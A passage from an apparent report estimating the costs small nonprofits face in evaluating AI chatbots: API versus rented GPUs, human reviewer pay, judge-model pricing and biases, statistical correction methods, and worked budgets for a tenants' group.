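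A group can avoid usage fees by running an open-weight model itself. This usually requires a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most large models. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* values an hour on an H100, a powerful data-center processor, at $2.50 in April 2026, and an hour on a smaller A10 at $1.50.

Renting pays off only if the processor produces enough text in each hour:

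Break-even output per hour = rental price per hour/API price per token

GPT-OSS-120B can run on one H100, which rents for about $2.50 an hour. The model's API price in autumn 2026 was $0.17 per million output tokens, so renting breaks even at about 14.7 million tokens an hour, or 4,100 a second. At 2,000 tokens per answer, this is more than 7,300 answers an hour. The charity's 600 answers would cost about 20 cents through the API, while a single hour's rental costs more than 12 times as much, and somebody would also have to install the model. The calculation leaves out the API's charge for input, but this changes little when the questions are short.

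Renting compares better when the alternative is paying usage fees for an expensive model. At $10 per million output tokens, an hour on the H100 costs the same as 125 answers. But the charity could not run GPT-6.2 Sol on its rented processor, because OpenAI does not release the model's files. It would have to switch to a different model, which makes sense if it is choosing one for its own service, but not if it wants to evaluate ChatGPT because its clients use it.

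A processor rented around the clock at $2.50 an hour costs about $1,825 a month, or $21,900 a year. It would have to produce more than five million answers a month to match the API price of GPT-OSS-120B. A charity with its own chatbot would almost always do better to pay by the token, unless it has another reason to run a private copy of the model.

One such reason is stability. Giordano and Razniewski point out that companies can change or withdraw closed models without explaining what has changed. A downloaded model stays the same, so a group can repeat last year's test on it.

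Privacy is the more pressing reason. Past inquiries may mention debts, illnesses or violent partners, and the terms for handling such data vary by company and plan. Google uses what people send through its free API tier to improve its products, but not what they send through the paid one. Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Some customers can pay to have their data processed in a chosen region, though it still goes to an outside company. OpenAI charges 10% more for regional processing on recent models, which adds about $5 to the $50 test.

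Most groups can protect their clients' privacy by replacing the names, addresses and dates in their questions. A group needs to host the model itself when the details that identify a client also make the question hard, and its rules or promises to clients forbid sharing them. A small clinic testing a model on full patient records could be in this position. The strictest rules would also forbid a rented processor, because it belongs to another company, so the clinic would have to buy a computer. Assuming a suitable one costs $3,000, the clinic would spend as much as it would to rent an H100 for 1,200 hours, however rarely it used the computer.

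A community can't find out how a closed chatbot handles private data by hosting a model locally. If a clinic's clients type their medical histories into ChatGPT, the clinic can test that use only by sending histories to ChatGPT itself, and invented histories are safer to send than real ones.

### Storage and a public results page

Storing the results costs almost nothing. The 600 answers take up about five megabytes, even with their reasoning. OpenAI offers one gigabyte of searchable file storage free and charges $0.10 a day for each further gigabyte. The charity could also keep the files on an office computer. Agent tests produce more text, but all 141 runs of the invented 70-step agent would fit in about a gigabyte, even with the full input saved at every step. Screenshots and sound recordings would need more space.

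A simple public page might cost $100 a year, which is also an assumption, and most of the work is keeping it up to date. Journalists and other charities will want to see the questions, but Giordano and Razniewski warn that developers can collect published questions and answers as training data, which would inflate later scores. The charity could publish the rubric, the results and a sample of questions, and hold back the other questions for the next round.

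### When the API differs from the product

All these prices are for answers from an API, but the charity's clients use apps and websites. A test of voting information from seven chatbots, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the US midterm elections in autumn 2026, shows how this difference can lead to a dispute. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026) reports that 14% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

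Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface (API). The nonprofit answered that it had got comparable results on the web version. If so, using the API does not explain most of Claude's errors. A small charity that had tested only through the API could not have answered the objection.

The companies' own pages describe several differences between their apps and their APIs. According to the Fable 5.2 page, most Claude apps pass a question to another model when safeguards flag it as being about cybersecurity or biology, but API customers must set this up themselves. Housing questions are unlikely to trigger those safeguards, but the example shows that answers given under the same model name can differ between the app and the API.

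The model a client uses also depends on their subscription. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 to people on its Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans, so a tenant with a free account would not be using it. According to an OpenAI help page from the GPT-6 generation, the GPT-6 option in ChatGPT corresponds to the mid-range model, Sol, and GPT-6 Pro to the top model, Astra. The charity should ask clients which app and plan they use before it pays for the top model, because testing a cheaper one may be more realistic.

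Even with the right model, the app may answer differently from the API, for example because it remembers earlier conversations. The charity can measure the effect by typing some of its questions, say 50, into the app and comparing the grades with those from the API. If the two versions disagree on six questions, three in each direction, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points, which would rule out a large gap but not a small one. At three minutes per question, the typing would take two and a half hours for each product, and at most wages those hours would cost more than the 600 API answers from a cheap or mid-priced model.

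## The cost of human work: community reviewers, experts and staff

At the rate an Indian project paid in 2025, 200 ratings by community reviewers would cost about $44. If doctors did the same work at the average Nevada doctor's wage and spent five minutes on each answer, it would cost about $1,870. The housing charity needs both community and expert reviewers, and staff time to organize them.

### The Samiksha project in India

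CIP runs the Indian project, Samiksha, with Microsoft Research India and Karya, an organization that pays rural and low-income Indians for digital work. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes a June to August 2025 pilot on health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The researchers first interviewed five civil-society organizations, four of which already had chatbots, about what people ask and what makes a good answer.

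Fifteen Karya workers then wrote 810 questions, including whether eating papaya leaves helps with dengue and whether a woman could give birth normally after a Caesarean. The workers also adapted 260 questions from the organizations' chatbot records into each of the three languages, which added 780. These had less detail, and some made little sense outside the original conversation. The housing charity should expect the same problems with its old inquiries and allow time to rewrite them.

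Examples helped the writers but also influenced their choice of topics. After seeing a sample question about snake bites, several wrote about rat bites. Karya's coordinators read the questions, gave individual feedback and asked for revisions.

Twenty-three people, 12 of whom had also written questions, reviewed answers from three models. They rated single answers for clarity, helpfulness, apparent accuracy and completeness, chose the better of two answers, and recorded a spoken explanation for each judgment. Karya paid 10 rupees per question and 20 rupees per rating, while the five organizations received nothing.

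The full study added law, finance and education and covered 11 languages. In *Samiksha*, Bhat, Hamna and colleagues report that they interviewed 14 organizations and that Karya workers wrote 23,785 questions. Language experts rejected any questions that were too generic or read like an exam. The researchers collected answers from 17 models and dropped three with obvious faults, such as repeating the prompt or writing Indian languages in the Latin alphabet. They then collected about 150,000 human assessments of the other 14. A charity can save its reviewers' time in the same way by reading a few answers from each chatbot before the full test.

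### An estimate of what the workers earned

The estimates below multiply the pilot's pay rates by the published numbers of questions and ratings. They convert rupees at 91 to the dollar, the rate implied by a 2026 NDTV report on Karya's wages.

| | Pilot (estimate) | Full study (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, at 10 rupees | 1,590 questions: 15,900 rupees ($170) | 23,785 questions: 237,850 rupees ($2,600) |
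| Ratings, at 20 rupees | 4,860 ratings: 97,200 rupees ($1,070) | 150,000 ratings: 3,000,000 rupees ($33,000) |
| Total | 113,100 rupees ($1,240) | 3,237,850 rupees ($35,600) |

The pilot estimate assumes that three models answered 810 questions, and that one person rated each answer and each pair of answers. The estimate for the full study assumes that the pilot's rates still applied and that Karya paid for each of the 150,000 assessments once. But Bhat and colleagues count 84,519 single answers and pairs that two people reviewed. Paying for one rating of each would bring the total to about $21,200, and paying for two would bring it to about $39,800.

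The estimates leave out coordinators, training, language experts, software and researchers' salaries. Mulago Foundation's *Karya*, a funder's profile from April 2026, reports that Karya keeps about 30% of a contract's value and passes the rest to workers. At that rate, $35,600 in pay would imply a contract of about $50,800, not including the researchers' time. Karya also spends $4.20 to recruit each worker, and had already signed up about 134,500, according to its *End of The Year 2025* (2025). A charity that starts without reviewers or an app would pay more to set up a project of the same size.

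Payment per rating can also hide low hourly pay. Karya pays about $5 an hour for reading sentences aloud, which TIME puts at nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage. At 20 rupees per rating, a reviewer would have to finish one every 2.6 minutes to earn as much. Reading a long answer, scoring it on four criteria and recording the explanations probably takes longer. At ten minutes per rating, the pay would be about $1.30 an hour, still roughly five times the minimum that TIME's comparison implies. A charity should time a few reviewers before setting a rate. It can also simplify the task. After reviewers found the recordings difficult and slow, the Samiksha team asked for a spoken explanation on only one criterion, local relevance, in the full study.

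### What people noticed and judge models missed

In the pilot, two judge models also scored the answers. Their scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with people's scores (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The judge models gave most answers close to full marks, while people marked answers down for missing information, subtle errors and awkward language. When scores were averaged over many answers, people and judge models still ranked the three models being tested in broadly the same order. The housing charity might therefore be able to use a judge model to find out which chatbot is better, but that judge model could still be poor at spotting the answers that would mislead a tenant.

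Human raters and judge models disagreed more sharply in the full study. People who rated answers one at a time put GPT-5 last of the 14 models, while the judge models put it first. Bhat and colleagues describe its answers as wordy, full of jargon and short on practical advice for people in India. When one user wrote that they could not quit a job that paid very little under a contract that named no salary, GPT-5's suggestions included resigning.

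GPT-5's last place is weaker evidence against the model than it sounds, because it scored only 0.25 points below the top model on a scale from 1 to 3, and it came second when reviewers chose the better of two answers shown side by side. The charity should probably use side-by-side comparisons to choose between chatbots. To find out how often one chatbot gives unacceptable advice, it needs reviewers to score single answers, because the better of two answers can still be bad.

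When people rated answers one at a time, the models differed most on local knowledge. People speak Bengali in both India and Bangladesh, and some models answered Indian users as though they lived in Bangladesh. One user asked about paying an electricity bill online and got an answer about Bangladeshi payment apps. The judge models had no information about where users lived, and on average they gave higher marks for local relevance than for any other criterion. A judge model could also approve a fluent answer that gives a tenant in Leeds the rules for Scotland.

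The researchers partly corrected the judge models by showing them examples on which two reviewers had agreed. GPT-5 then fell from first to sixth in the automatic ranking. But the charity can use this method only after paying for some human ratings.

People don't always agree with each other either. In Samiksha, both sets of reviewers had the same top three models but differed on those in the middle. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study with Karya workers, had three people judge every item. Their agreement when choosing between two answers was 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study collected about 90,000 human judgments but used only 20 questions in each of ten languages. A small charity would do better to spend less on repeat ratings and more on adding questions.

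### Checking the facts

In the pilot, community reviewers without medical training found it hard to say whether an answer was correct. In the full study, reviewers instead chose whether they would trust the answer completely, trust it after checking, or want an expert to check it. People can answer this honestly and still be wrong about the facts. For example, a tenant may completely trust an answer that gives the wrong eviction date.

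The Samiksha team also held workshops on health, education and finance with 11 experts from six organizations. The health experts objected to answers that offered yoga or home treatments alongside advice to see a doctor, because a frightened patient might try the remedy and put off the visit. Community reviewers might well have found such an answer helpful. Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* says that experts confirmed the community reviewers' judgments on a sample of answers. But according to Bhat and colleagues, the workshops used only a small set of questions and were mainly for discussion. They are therefore weak evidence that the ratings reflect whether answers are correct.

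Few evaluations disclose how many hours their experts worked. *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025), on a Korean test of professional knowledge, gives more detail than most about its human labor. Twenty-three graduates spent eight working days preparing the questions for about $14,000 in total, or nearly 1,600 hours at their average wage of $8.83 an hour. But most of this work was turning documents into usable text, and the graduates were not hired as doctors or lawyers.

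The cost of expert review therefore has to be estimated from wages. Nevada Workforce's *OEWS Summary Dashboard Full* gives an average of $112.21 an hour in 2024 for doctors outside the listed specialties. Because the data cap hourly wages at $115, the true average may be higher. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) puts the average US wage across all jobs at $69,770 a year in May 2025, or about $33.54 an hour for full-time work. The table below uses that average as a stand-in for the wage of a social worker or housing adviser, and an assumed $90 an hour for a lawyer.

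### Comparing reviewers' pay

Published rates for less specialized reviewers vary widely. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions* (2023) aimed to pay crowd workers in the US, Britain and Canada $15 an hour. *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (2023) used an outside company whose reviewers started at $14 to $30 an hour, depending on where they lived. For *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three US students each received a $75 gift card for about six hours' work.

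| Reviewer | Pay per hour | 200 ratings at five minutes each (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Karya worker, India, 2026 (rate for reading aloud) | $5 | $83 |
| Graduate, South Korea, 2025 | $8.83 | $147 |
| Student, US, 2025 | $12.50 | $208 |
| Crowd worker, US, Britain or Canada, 2023 | $15 | $250 |
| Contracted multilingual reviewer, 2023 | $14 to $30 | $233 to $500 |
| Social worker or housing adviser (US average wage, 2025) | $33.54 | $559 |
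| Lawyer (assumed wage) | $90 | $1,500 |
| Doctor, Nevada, 2024 | $112.21 | $1,870 |

These figures exclude payroll taxes, benefits, platform fees and recruitment. Professionals who bill by the hour usually charge more than an employee's wage. The price of one human rating, *w* in the cost formula, ranges from 22 cents at Samiksha's rate to more than $9 for a doctor.

The cheapest reviewers can rarely replace members of the community. A worker in Kerala can't tell the housing charity how a Somali-speaking tenant in London would react to an answer, and a charity that employs tenants as reviewers has to follow local wage laws. General crowd workers also need screening. In the 2023 health study, the researchers paid candidates $2 for each screening test, which lasted about six minutes, and kept only those who agreed with them at least 80% of the time. A budget based only on the final ratings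 would leave out the cost of these tests.

Reference answers can greatly reduce the need for experts. The three students in *Flaw or Artifact?* were comparing each response with a known correct answer, so they could produce 10,800 ratings in about 18 hours, or one every six seconds, at two cents each. Comparing advice about eviction would take much longer, but the charity can still pay a lawyer to write the correct answers once.

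A lawyer who spent five minutes on each of the charity's usual 600 answers to 100 questions would need 50 hours, or $4,500 at the assumed wage. If the lawyer instead spent 15 minutes writing a reference answer to each question, the work would take 25 hours and cost $2,250. Trained volunteers could then compare the 600 answers with the references, which the charity could reuse in later rounds unless the law had changed. The lawyer would still have to check any errors that the charity planned to publish.

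### Who in a nonprofit can do the work

Large nonprofits already struggle to find people who can evaluate AI. *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (Ali, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 15 technology leaders and AI specialists between March and May 2025. Seven described a gap between their colleagues' everyday use of AI and the skills needed to run it reliably. Their organizations could not match private-sector salaries, and staff without specialist knowledge often had to judge which tools to buy. Most interviewees worked for large international environmental organizations, so the study doesn't measure the problem in small groups. But a tenants' association would probably find it at least as hard to hire an AI engineer as an international charity with its own technology department.

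Small groups also lose knowledge when volunteers leave. For *AMINA*, Mokhberi, Das and Ahmed (2026) interviewed 27 people from 17 charitable groups run by Iranian immigrants, most with no more than 50 members. One interviewee described volunteers new to the country who left for paid work once they had settled, taking what they knew with them. A volunteer had suggested joining a donation program but left before anyone could follow it up. The same could happen to an evaluation if only the volunteer who set up the software knows how to run it. The charity should budget for written instructions and a second person who has used them.

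Most of the work doesn't require an engineer. A housing adviser can write questions, explain the rubric to reviewers and decide which mistakes are dangerous. For a small test, someone comfortable with spreadsheets can collect the answers by hand. The charity may need outside help, perhaps from a volunteer or university partner, to set up an evaluation harness or calculate margins of error. Whoever helps should avoid jargon. CIP found that words such as "evals" and "judges" seemed distant to its Indian partners, and that conversations went better when they started from the community's own situations.

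The hours of ordinary staff are still expensive. If an adviser takes 20 minutes to write and check each question, 100 questions take about 33 hours, or about $1,100 at the average US wage. By comparison, 600 answers from a top model cost roughly $50. The adviser also has less time for tenants. Grants may not pay to replace those hours, because funders tend to prefer projects with low overhead, according to earlier research cited by Ali and colleagues.

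### When unpaid consultation is a hidden subsidy

Samiksha paid the workers who wrote questions and rated answers, but not the organizations that helped decide what to ask and what counted as a good answer. After the pilot, Hamna and colleagues planned to pay organizations as their involvement grew. The 14 organizations interviewed for the full study were also unpaid.

Consultation becomes a hidden subsidy when a group does work that the project would otherwise have to buy, and other people get most of the benefit. A short conversation about a group's work need not be a subsidy, especially if the group will use the results. Seven of the 14 organizations had already launched chatbots and could learn from the study which models suited their users. In the pilot, organizations also supplied chatbot records for which they had already obtained users' consent. Preparing these records takes skilled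 staff time, and the resulting tests can help AI companies improve their products.

Unpaid work also affects who can take part. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of resources may keep civil-society organizations from contributing much to AI evaluations. An organization with a policy team can spare someone for an afternoon more easily than one whose only adviser has clients waiting.

Mokhberi and colleagues recorded 38.5 hours of unpaid interviews with the Iranian groups, which would have cost about $1,290 at the average US wage. If the housing charity asks six tenants to spend three hours each discussing what makes a good answer, it should budget for 18 hours. It should also offer to pay the tenants, because some would otherwise lose wages by attending.

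## The cost of automatic grading and how far it can replace people

A judge model could grade the housing charity's 600 answers for between 24 cents and $19 at November 2026 prices, while an adviser who spent five minutes on each would cost about $1,680. The charity still needs some human ratings to check the judge's grades. How many more it needs depends on how closely the judge's scores follow people's.

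### One judge call and its price

In a judge call, the harness sends the judge model a question, the chatbot's answer and the rubric, and gets back a score, usually with a reason. In *Towards Representative, Trustworthy and Scalable Multilingual, Multi-cultural Evaluation*, Sitaram gives an example in which the judge compares two explanations of quantum entanglement and picks the second as "more precise and still easy to understand". The charity would probably also send its lawyer's reference answer, so that the judge could check the chatbot's eviction date against the right one.

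The price of a judge call, *g* in the cost formula, depends on the same token prices as the price of an answer. The estimates below assume that each call uses 1,500 input tokens (100 for the question, 500 each for the answer and the reference answer, and 400 for the rubric and instructions) and 500 output tokens, most of them reasoning.

| Judge model | One call | 600 answers, one call each | 600 answers, ten criteria scored separately | The same with a panel of three judges |
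|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0.04 cents | $0.24 | $2.40 | $7.20 |
| Middling | 0.8 cents | $4.80 | $48 | $144 |
| Top | 3.2 cents | $19.20 | $192 | $576 |

Scoring ten criteria separately costs ten times as much as scoring them together because every call sends the question and answer again. For Samiksha, Bhat and colleagues used a separate prompt for each of four criteria and report 1.3 million judge calls in all. Those calls would cost about $520 at the table's cheap rate and $10,400 at its middle rate. The team instead ran open-weight judges on its own hardware to save money and keep control of the set-up.

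Longer answers also cost more to grade. One call to a mid-range judge model costs about 7.7 cents if it has to read a 35,000-token record of an agent's work. Grading 141 such runs on ten criteria, with a separate call for each, would cost about $109.

The choice of judge can matter even more. In *PaperBench* (2025), AI agents try to reproduce 20 research papers and are graded on 8,316 criteria. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, grading cost $66 per paper with OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge and would have cost about $830 with o1. For all 20 papers, that is $1,320 with o3-mini or about $16,600 with o1. The o1 total is about twice the $8,000 in API fees for having an o1 agent attempt the papers.

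The PaperBench team had evidence that the cheaper judge, o3-mini, was good enough. The team graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared five judge models' grades with its own. o3-mini scored 0.83 on F1, a measure that penalizes both false passes and missed passes and equals 1 for a perfect judge, and the team considered it the most cost-effective of the five. A version of the test that doesn't run the agents' code cut the cost of grading to $10 per paper.

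### Known biases

Judge models make systematic errors. *Metric Match* (2026) lists three: favoring an answer because of its position, because it is long, or because the judge model wrote it. Sitaram adds "optimism bias", or leniency. The Samiksha studies tested for all four and got mixed results.

All four judges in the full study showed a small position bias, favoring whichever answer came first. The bias was largest for Sarvam-M, an Indian model, at 4.8%. A charity can cancel it out by running each comparison twice, once in each order, which doubles the price.

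Evidence that judges favored their own answers was weaker. Three of the four judges ranked their own answers second, but people also rated one of them, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, the best of all. Hamna and colleagues report that in the pilot, Sarvam-M as a judge ranked another model's answers above its own.

The judges' leniency and their preference for shorter or longer answers varied with the set-up. In the full study, judges gave shorter answers higher scores on average, contrary to earlier research, possibly because the rubric told them to flag answers that were "repetitive or too long". The pilot's judges gave nearly everything full marks, but the full study's judges averaged about 2.5 out of 3, close to people's 2.57. (The judges' average includes scores for three weak models that people did not rate.) A charity therefore has to measure a judge's bias with its own rubric rather than subtract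 a published figure.

Judges are less dependable in smaller languages. In the full study, they gave similar scores to more than 98% of English answers, but one pair did so for only 86% of Assamese answers. Sitaram advises particular caution in languages with little training data.

Judges can also agree with each other without agreeing with people, so paying for several of them doesn't expose a bias they share. The four judges agreed with each other on 92% of side-by-side comparisons, but the correlation between their ranking of the models and people's was only 0.27. All four, for example, gave GPT-5 high scores, though it came last in people's ratings of single answers.

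### Checking a judge against people

The people who check a judge should use the same rubric as the judge and rate a random sample of the answers it graded, without seeing its scores. If staff instead pick answers that look interesting, they will measure the judge's accuracy only on answers of that kind.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends at least 30 human-rated answers for each system under test, with 15 as the absolute minimum. For two chatbots, that means 60 answers. If two people rate each answer, the 120 ratings cost about $335 at the average US wage or $900 at the assumed lawyer's wage, far more than most of the judge costs in the table. Thirty rated answers also give only a rough estimate of the judge's quality. If the measured correlation is 0.6, the true one could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

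The rate at which a judge agrees with people can be misleading. If people pass 80% of answers, a judge that passes everything will agree with them 80% of the time without finding any errors. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's choices with people's in about 55,000 pairs of chatbot answers. The model and people agreed on 68% of the pairs, but the correlation was only 0.18.

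A judge's uncorrected scores can mislead even when they correlate highly with human ratings. Arawjo gives an example with invented data, in which a student adds plain-writing rules to a chatbot and has a judge score 60 answers from each version. The new version writes shorter answers, but the judge gives longer answers higher scores, so the two versions get the same score. The student then rates 15 answers from each version by hand. These ratings agree closely with the judge's, at 0.83 out of 1, but using them to correct the judge's scores puts the plain version ahead by 1.43 points on a 25-point scale. A housing charity that asks a chatbot for shorter, simpler answers could run into the same problem.

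### Combining a few human ratings with many judge scores

The correction in that example is called prediction-powered inference. It uses the human-rated sample to measure how far the judge is off, then adjusts the judge's average for the whole test. Suppose a chatbot answers 500 questions and the judge passes 88% of the answers. People rate a random 100 of them:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
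| People pass | 76 | 4 |
| People fail | 10 | 10 |

People passed 80 of these answers and the judge passed 86, so the judge's pass rate was 6 points too high. Subtracting 6 points from 88% gives an estimated pass rate of 82%.

This simple version can be worse than ignoring the judge. Here its margin of error is 8.0 points, compared with 7.8 from the 100 human ratings alone, because the judge's mistakes add noise. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes an improved method, PPI++, which adjusts how much the judge's scores count. In this example it would give them about half weight, for an estimate of 81% and a margin of 6.9 points. Although the judge agreed with people on 86% of the answers, adding 500 judge scores narrowed the margin by less than a point compared with using the human ratings alone.

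The possible saving depends on *r*, the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in people's ratings that the judge's scores can predict. With unlimited judge scores, the charity knows that share almost exactly, so it needs human ratings only for the rest. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, derives the minimum:

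Human ratings needed = ratings needed without a judge × (1 − r²)

The table applies Kim's formulas to a test that would otherwise need 200 human ratings, each of an answer to a different question.

| Correlation (r) | Largest possible saving | Ratings needed with 400 judged answers | Ratings needed with unlimited judged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 1.7% | 199 | 197 |
| 0.18 | 3.2% | 197 | 194 |
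| 0.45 | 20% | 178 | 160 |
| 0.63 | 40% | 151 | 121 |
| 0.80 | 64% | 106 | 72 |

The first row shows the correlation from the Samiksha pilot, where even an unlimited number of judge scores would have saved three ratings out of 200. Arawjo recommends aiming for an *r*² of at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63) and dropping the judge if *r*² is below 0.2.

Small charities must also prepare extra questions to get the extra judge scores, since repeat runs on the same questions don't help much. With a correlation of 0.8 and 400 judged answers, a charity saves 94 ratings, worth about $263 at the average US wage, but it needs 400 questions instead of 200. If an adviser takes 20 minutes to write and check each one, the extra 200 cost about $2,240. The method saves money only if the charity can prepare each extra question for less than about $1.30, or roughly two minutes of an adviser's time.

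The method suits an organization that runs its own chatbot and has thousands of real questions and answers on file. It could have a judge score them all every month for a few dollars and pay people to rate a random sample. If the judge is reliable on some topics and poor on others, people can rate more answers on the topics where it is poor. Kim finds that this reduces the number of human ratings needed by at most 12.9% in the cases examined, and by barely 2% when the difference between topics is moderate, so a small organization can usually skip this adjustment.

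A low correlation may be partly due to disagreement among the people rating the answers. Suppose two people's ratings of the same answers have a correlation of 0.5. Even a judge that perfectly matched the average view of a large group would then have a correlation of only about 0.71 with one person's ratings, and could save at most half of the ratings. The pilot's 0.13 therefore probably understates how well its judges matched community opinion. But even if the correlation between two raters had been as low as 0.25, the corrected figure would be only 0.26. Having several people rate each answer raises the measured correlation but requires more ratings.

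### Choosing a chatbot or stating a failure rate

A judge that is equally lenient with two chatbots can still pick the better one. But if its errors favor one chatbot, collecting more scores only makes the wrong result look more certain.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, compared machine translation systems using one judge's uncorrected scores. The ranges that should have contained the true difference 95% of the time did so only about 30% of the time. Prediction-powered inference brought that figure close to 95%, with narrower ranges than human ratings alone gave.

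They also show that the saving in a comparison depends on a different correlation. For each question, the charity would subtract people's rating of chatbot B from their rating of chatbot A, do the same with the judge's scores, and correlate the two sets of differences. A judge might correctly give both chatbots low scores on questions about lodgers but be unable to tell which one answered worse. Its scores would then follow people's fairly well but be little help in choosing between the chatbots.

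The charity could have people compare the two chatbots on 30 shared questions if the choice is easy to undo. If people clearly favor the same chatbot as the judge, this check is probably enough.

To publish a failure rate, the charity needs to know how often the judge misses bad answers and how often it flags good ones. Suppose 30 of 600 answers contain a dangerous error, and the judge catches 90% of bad answers but also flags 5% of good ones. It will flag 27 bad answers and about 29 good ones, for an apparent failure rate of 9% instead of 5%. If 120 answers were bad, the apparent rate would be 22% instead of 20%. False alarms distort the result most when errors are rare, as a charity would hope dangerous ones are. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most evaluations either treat judges' verdicts as the truth or apply rough corrections.

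The same judge would be very useful for finding errors. A lawyer could check the 56 flagged answers in under five hours, for about $420 at the assumed wage, instead of spending 50 hours and $4,500 on all 600. The lawyer would find 27 of the 30 dangerous answers, and the charity could warn its advisers about them. To estimate the failure rate, the lawyer would also have to check a random sample of the answers the judge passed. Hamna and colleagues similarly recommend that judges sort answers and people review the most important or risky cases. But this invented judge's scores have a correlation of about 0.64 with the truth, far higher than the correlation between the pilot's judges and people's ratings.

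### Tuning a judge on community ratings

Samiksha tuned two of its judges with examples on which two reviewers had agreed, matched to the subject and language of each answer. The correlation between Sarvam-M's ranking of the models and people's ranking rose by 80% and became statistically significant. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, whose ranking was already closer to people's, improved only slightly.

Choosing a better judge may therefore help as much as tuning a poor one. Before any tuning, Qwen3-235B-Instruct had picked the same top three models as people in nine of the 11 languages. A charity that has human ratings can test several judges against them for a few dollars. The Samiksha result also concerns only the order of the models, so it doesn't show that the tuned judge got better at spotting individual bad answers.

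Bhat and colleagues don't report how many human ratings the examples required. Suppose the housing charity wants 20 examples and its two reviewers fully agree on half of the answers they read. Each reviewer would have to rate 40 answers, and the 80 ratings would cost about $224 at the average US wage. If each example is 700 tokens long, the longer prompt would also raise the price of a middling judge call from 0.8 to 3.6 cents. Grading 600 answers would then cost $21.60, before any discount for repeated text.

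The charity can't reuse those 80 ratings to check the judge. Arawjo warns that even informal prompt changes made after looking at disagreements can fit the judge to those answers and make it seem better than it is. Another 60 ratings for the check bring the total to 140, or about $391. Having people rate 200 answers directly would cost $559 but wouldn't depend on the judge being reliable. Tuning is more likely to be worthwhile if the charity uses the same judge for several rounds, but the judge would need a new check whenever its model, the rubric or the chatbots changed.

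## Three worked budgets for small organizations

A tenants' group could compare three chatbots for about $2,400 in cash and 146 hours of volunteer time. A health charity testing five models in one language would need about $14,000, and a benefits-advice group testing agents that fill in forms would need about $11,400. The organizations are hypothetical, and these figures are middle estimates. The high estimates are more than ten times the low ones.

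In the budgets below, cash includes fees and the wages of paid staff for the hours they spend on the test. Volunteers' hours appear separately, valued at $36.14 an hour, the US estimate for 2025 in Independent Sector's *Volunteers Strengthen Communities and the Economy* (2026). Token prices are the full list prices of November 2026. Wages and reviewers' rates date from 2023 to 2025, except where the table marks them as assumed.

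The low column combines all the cheap assumptions and the high column all the expensive ones, so most real budgets should fall between them. In a later round, each group replaces a fifth of its questions or tasks and reuses the rest. The totals are unrounded so that readers can check the sums, but only the first digit or two of each is meaningful.

### Case A: a tenants' group chooses a chatbot

The group has no paid staff and wants to recommend one of three chatbots to its members. Volunteers write 250 questions about housing rights and use official guidance to draft a correct answer to each. The harness sends each question to each chatbot three times, which produces 2,250 answers, and a judge model grades them all. A lawyer then checks a random sample.

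| Case A | Low | Middle | High | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | $2 | $137 | $414 | Prices sourced; answer length and searches assumed |
| Judge calls | $1 | $18 | $180 | Prices sourced; length assumed |
| Lawyer | $675 | $2,250 | $7,875 | Hours and $90 wage assumed |
| Cash, first round | $678 | $2,405 | $8,469 | |
| Cash, later round | $678 | $1,505 | $3,969 | |
| Donated hours, first round | 75 ($2,711) | 146 ($5,276) | 250 ($9,035) | Hours assumed; value sourced |
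| Donated hours, later round | 22 ($795) | 42 ($1,518) | 75 ($2,711) | Hours assumed; value sourced |

The middle column assumes mid-range models with two web searches per answer. The lawyer spends three minutes on each of the 250 draft answers and five minutes on each of 150 chatbot answers. In the terms of the cost formula, with one round and no cash spent on upkeep, this is:

$1,125 + [3 × 250 × 3 × ($0.061 + 1 × $0.008) + 150 × $7.50] = $2,405

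In the low column, the models are cheap and have no web search, and the lawyer checks only 90 chatbot answers, 30 per chatbot. That budget is risky for housing questions, because the models can't look up recent changes in the law and nobody qualified has checked the volunteers' draft answers. In the high column, the lawyer writes all 250 correct answers and checks 300 chatbot answers.

The lawyer is the largest cash cost in every column and accounts for 94% of the middle budget. If a law school clinic did this work for free, the group would pay only $155. Asking each question once instead of three times would save $104, so the group has little reason to cut the repeat runs.

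The volunteers' time is worth more than twice what the group spends in cash. In the middle estimate, they spend 83 hours on questions and draft answers, 18 agreeing on what matters, and 16 setting up the software and typing some questions into the chatbots' apps. Tenants spend another 13 hours rating the lawyer's sample for clarity, and the write-up takes 16. If the group had to pay for all 146 hours at the average US wage, its cash bill would rise to about $7,300.

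This test is large enough for the decision. If two chatbots disagree on 18% of the questions, 250 shared questions give an 80% chance of detecting a real lead of about 7 percentage points. Three chatbots make three pairs to compare, so the group should be a little more cautious about a narrow win.

The group probably doesn't need to test a specialist legal model, because few tenants will be using one and access to OpenAI's legal configurations can require approval. Including one would add little to the bill, though, since OpenAI lists a legal configuration of GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price as the ordinary version.

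### Case B: a health charity tests five models in one language

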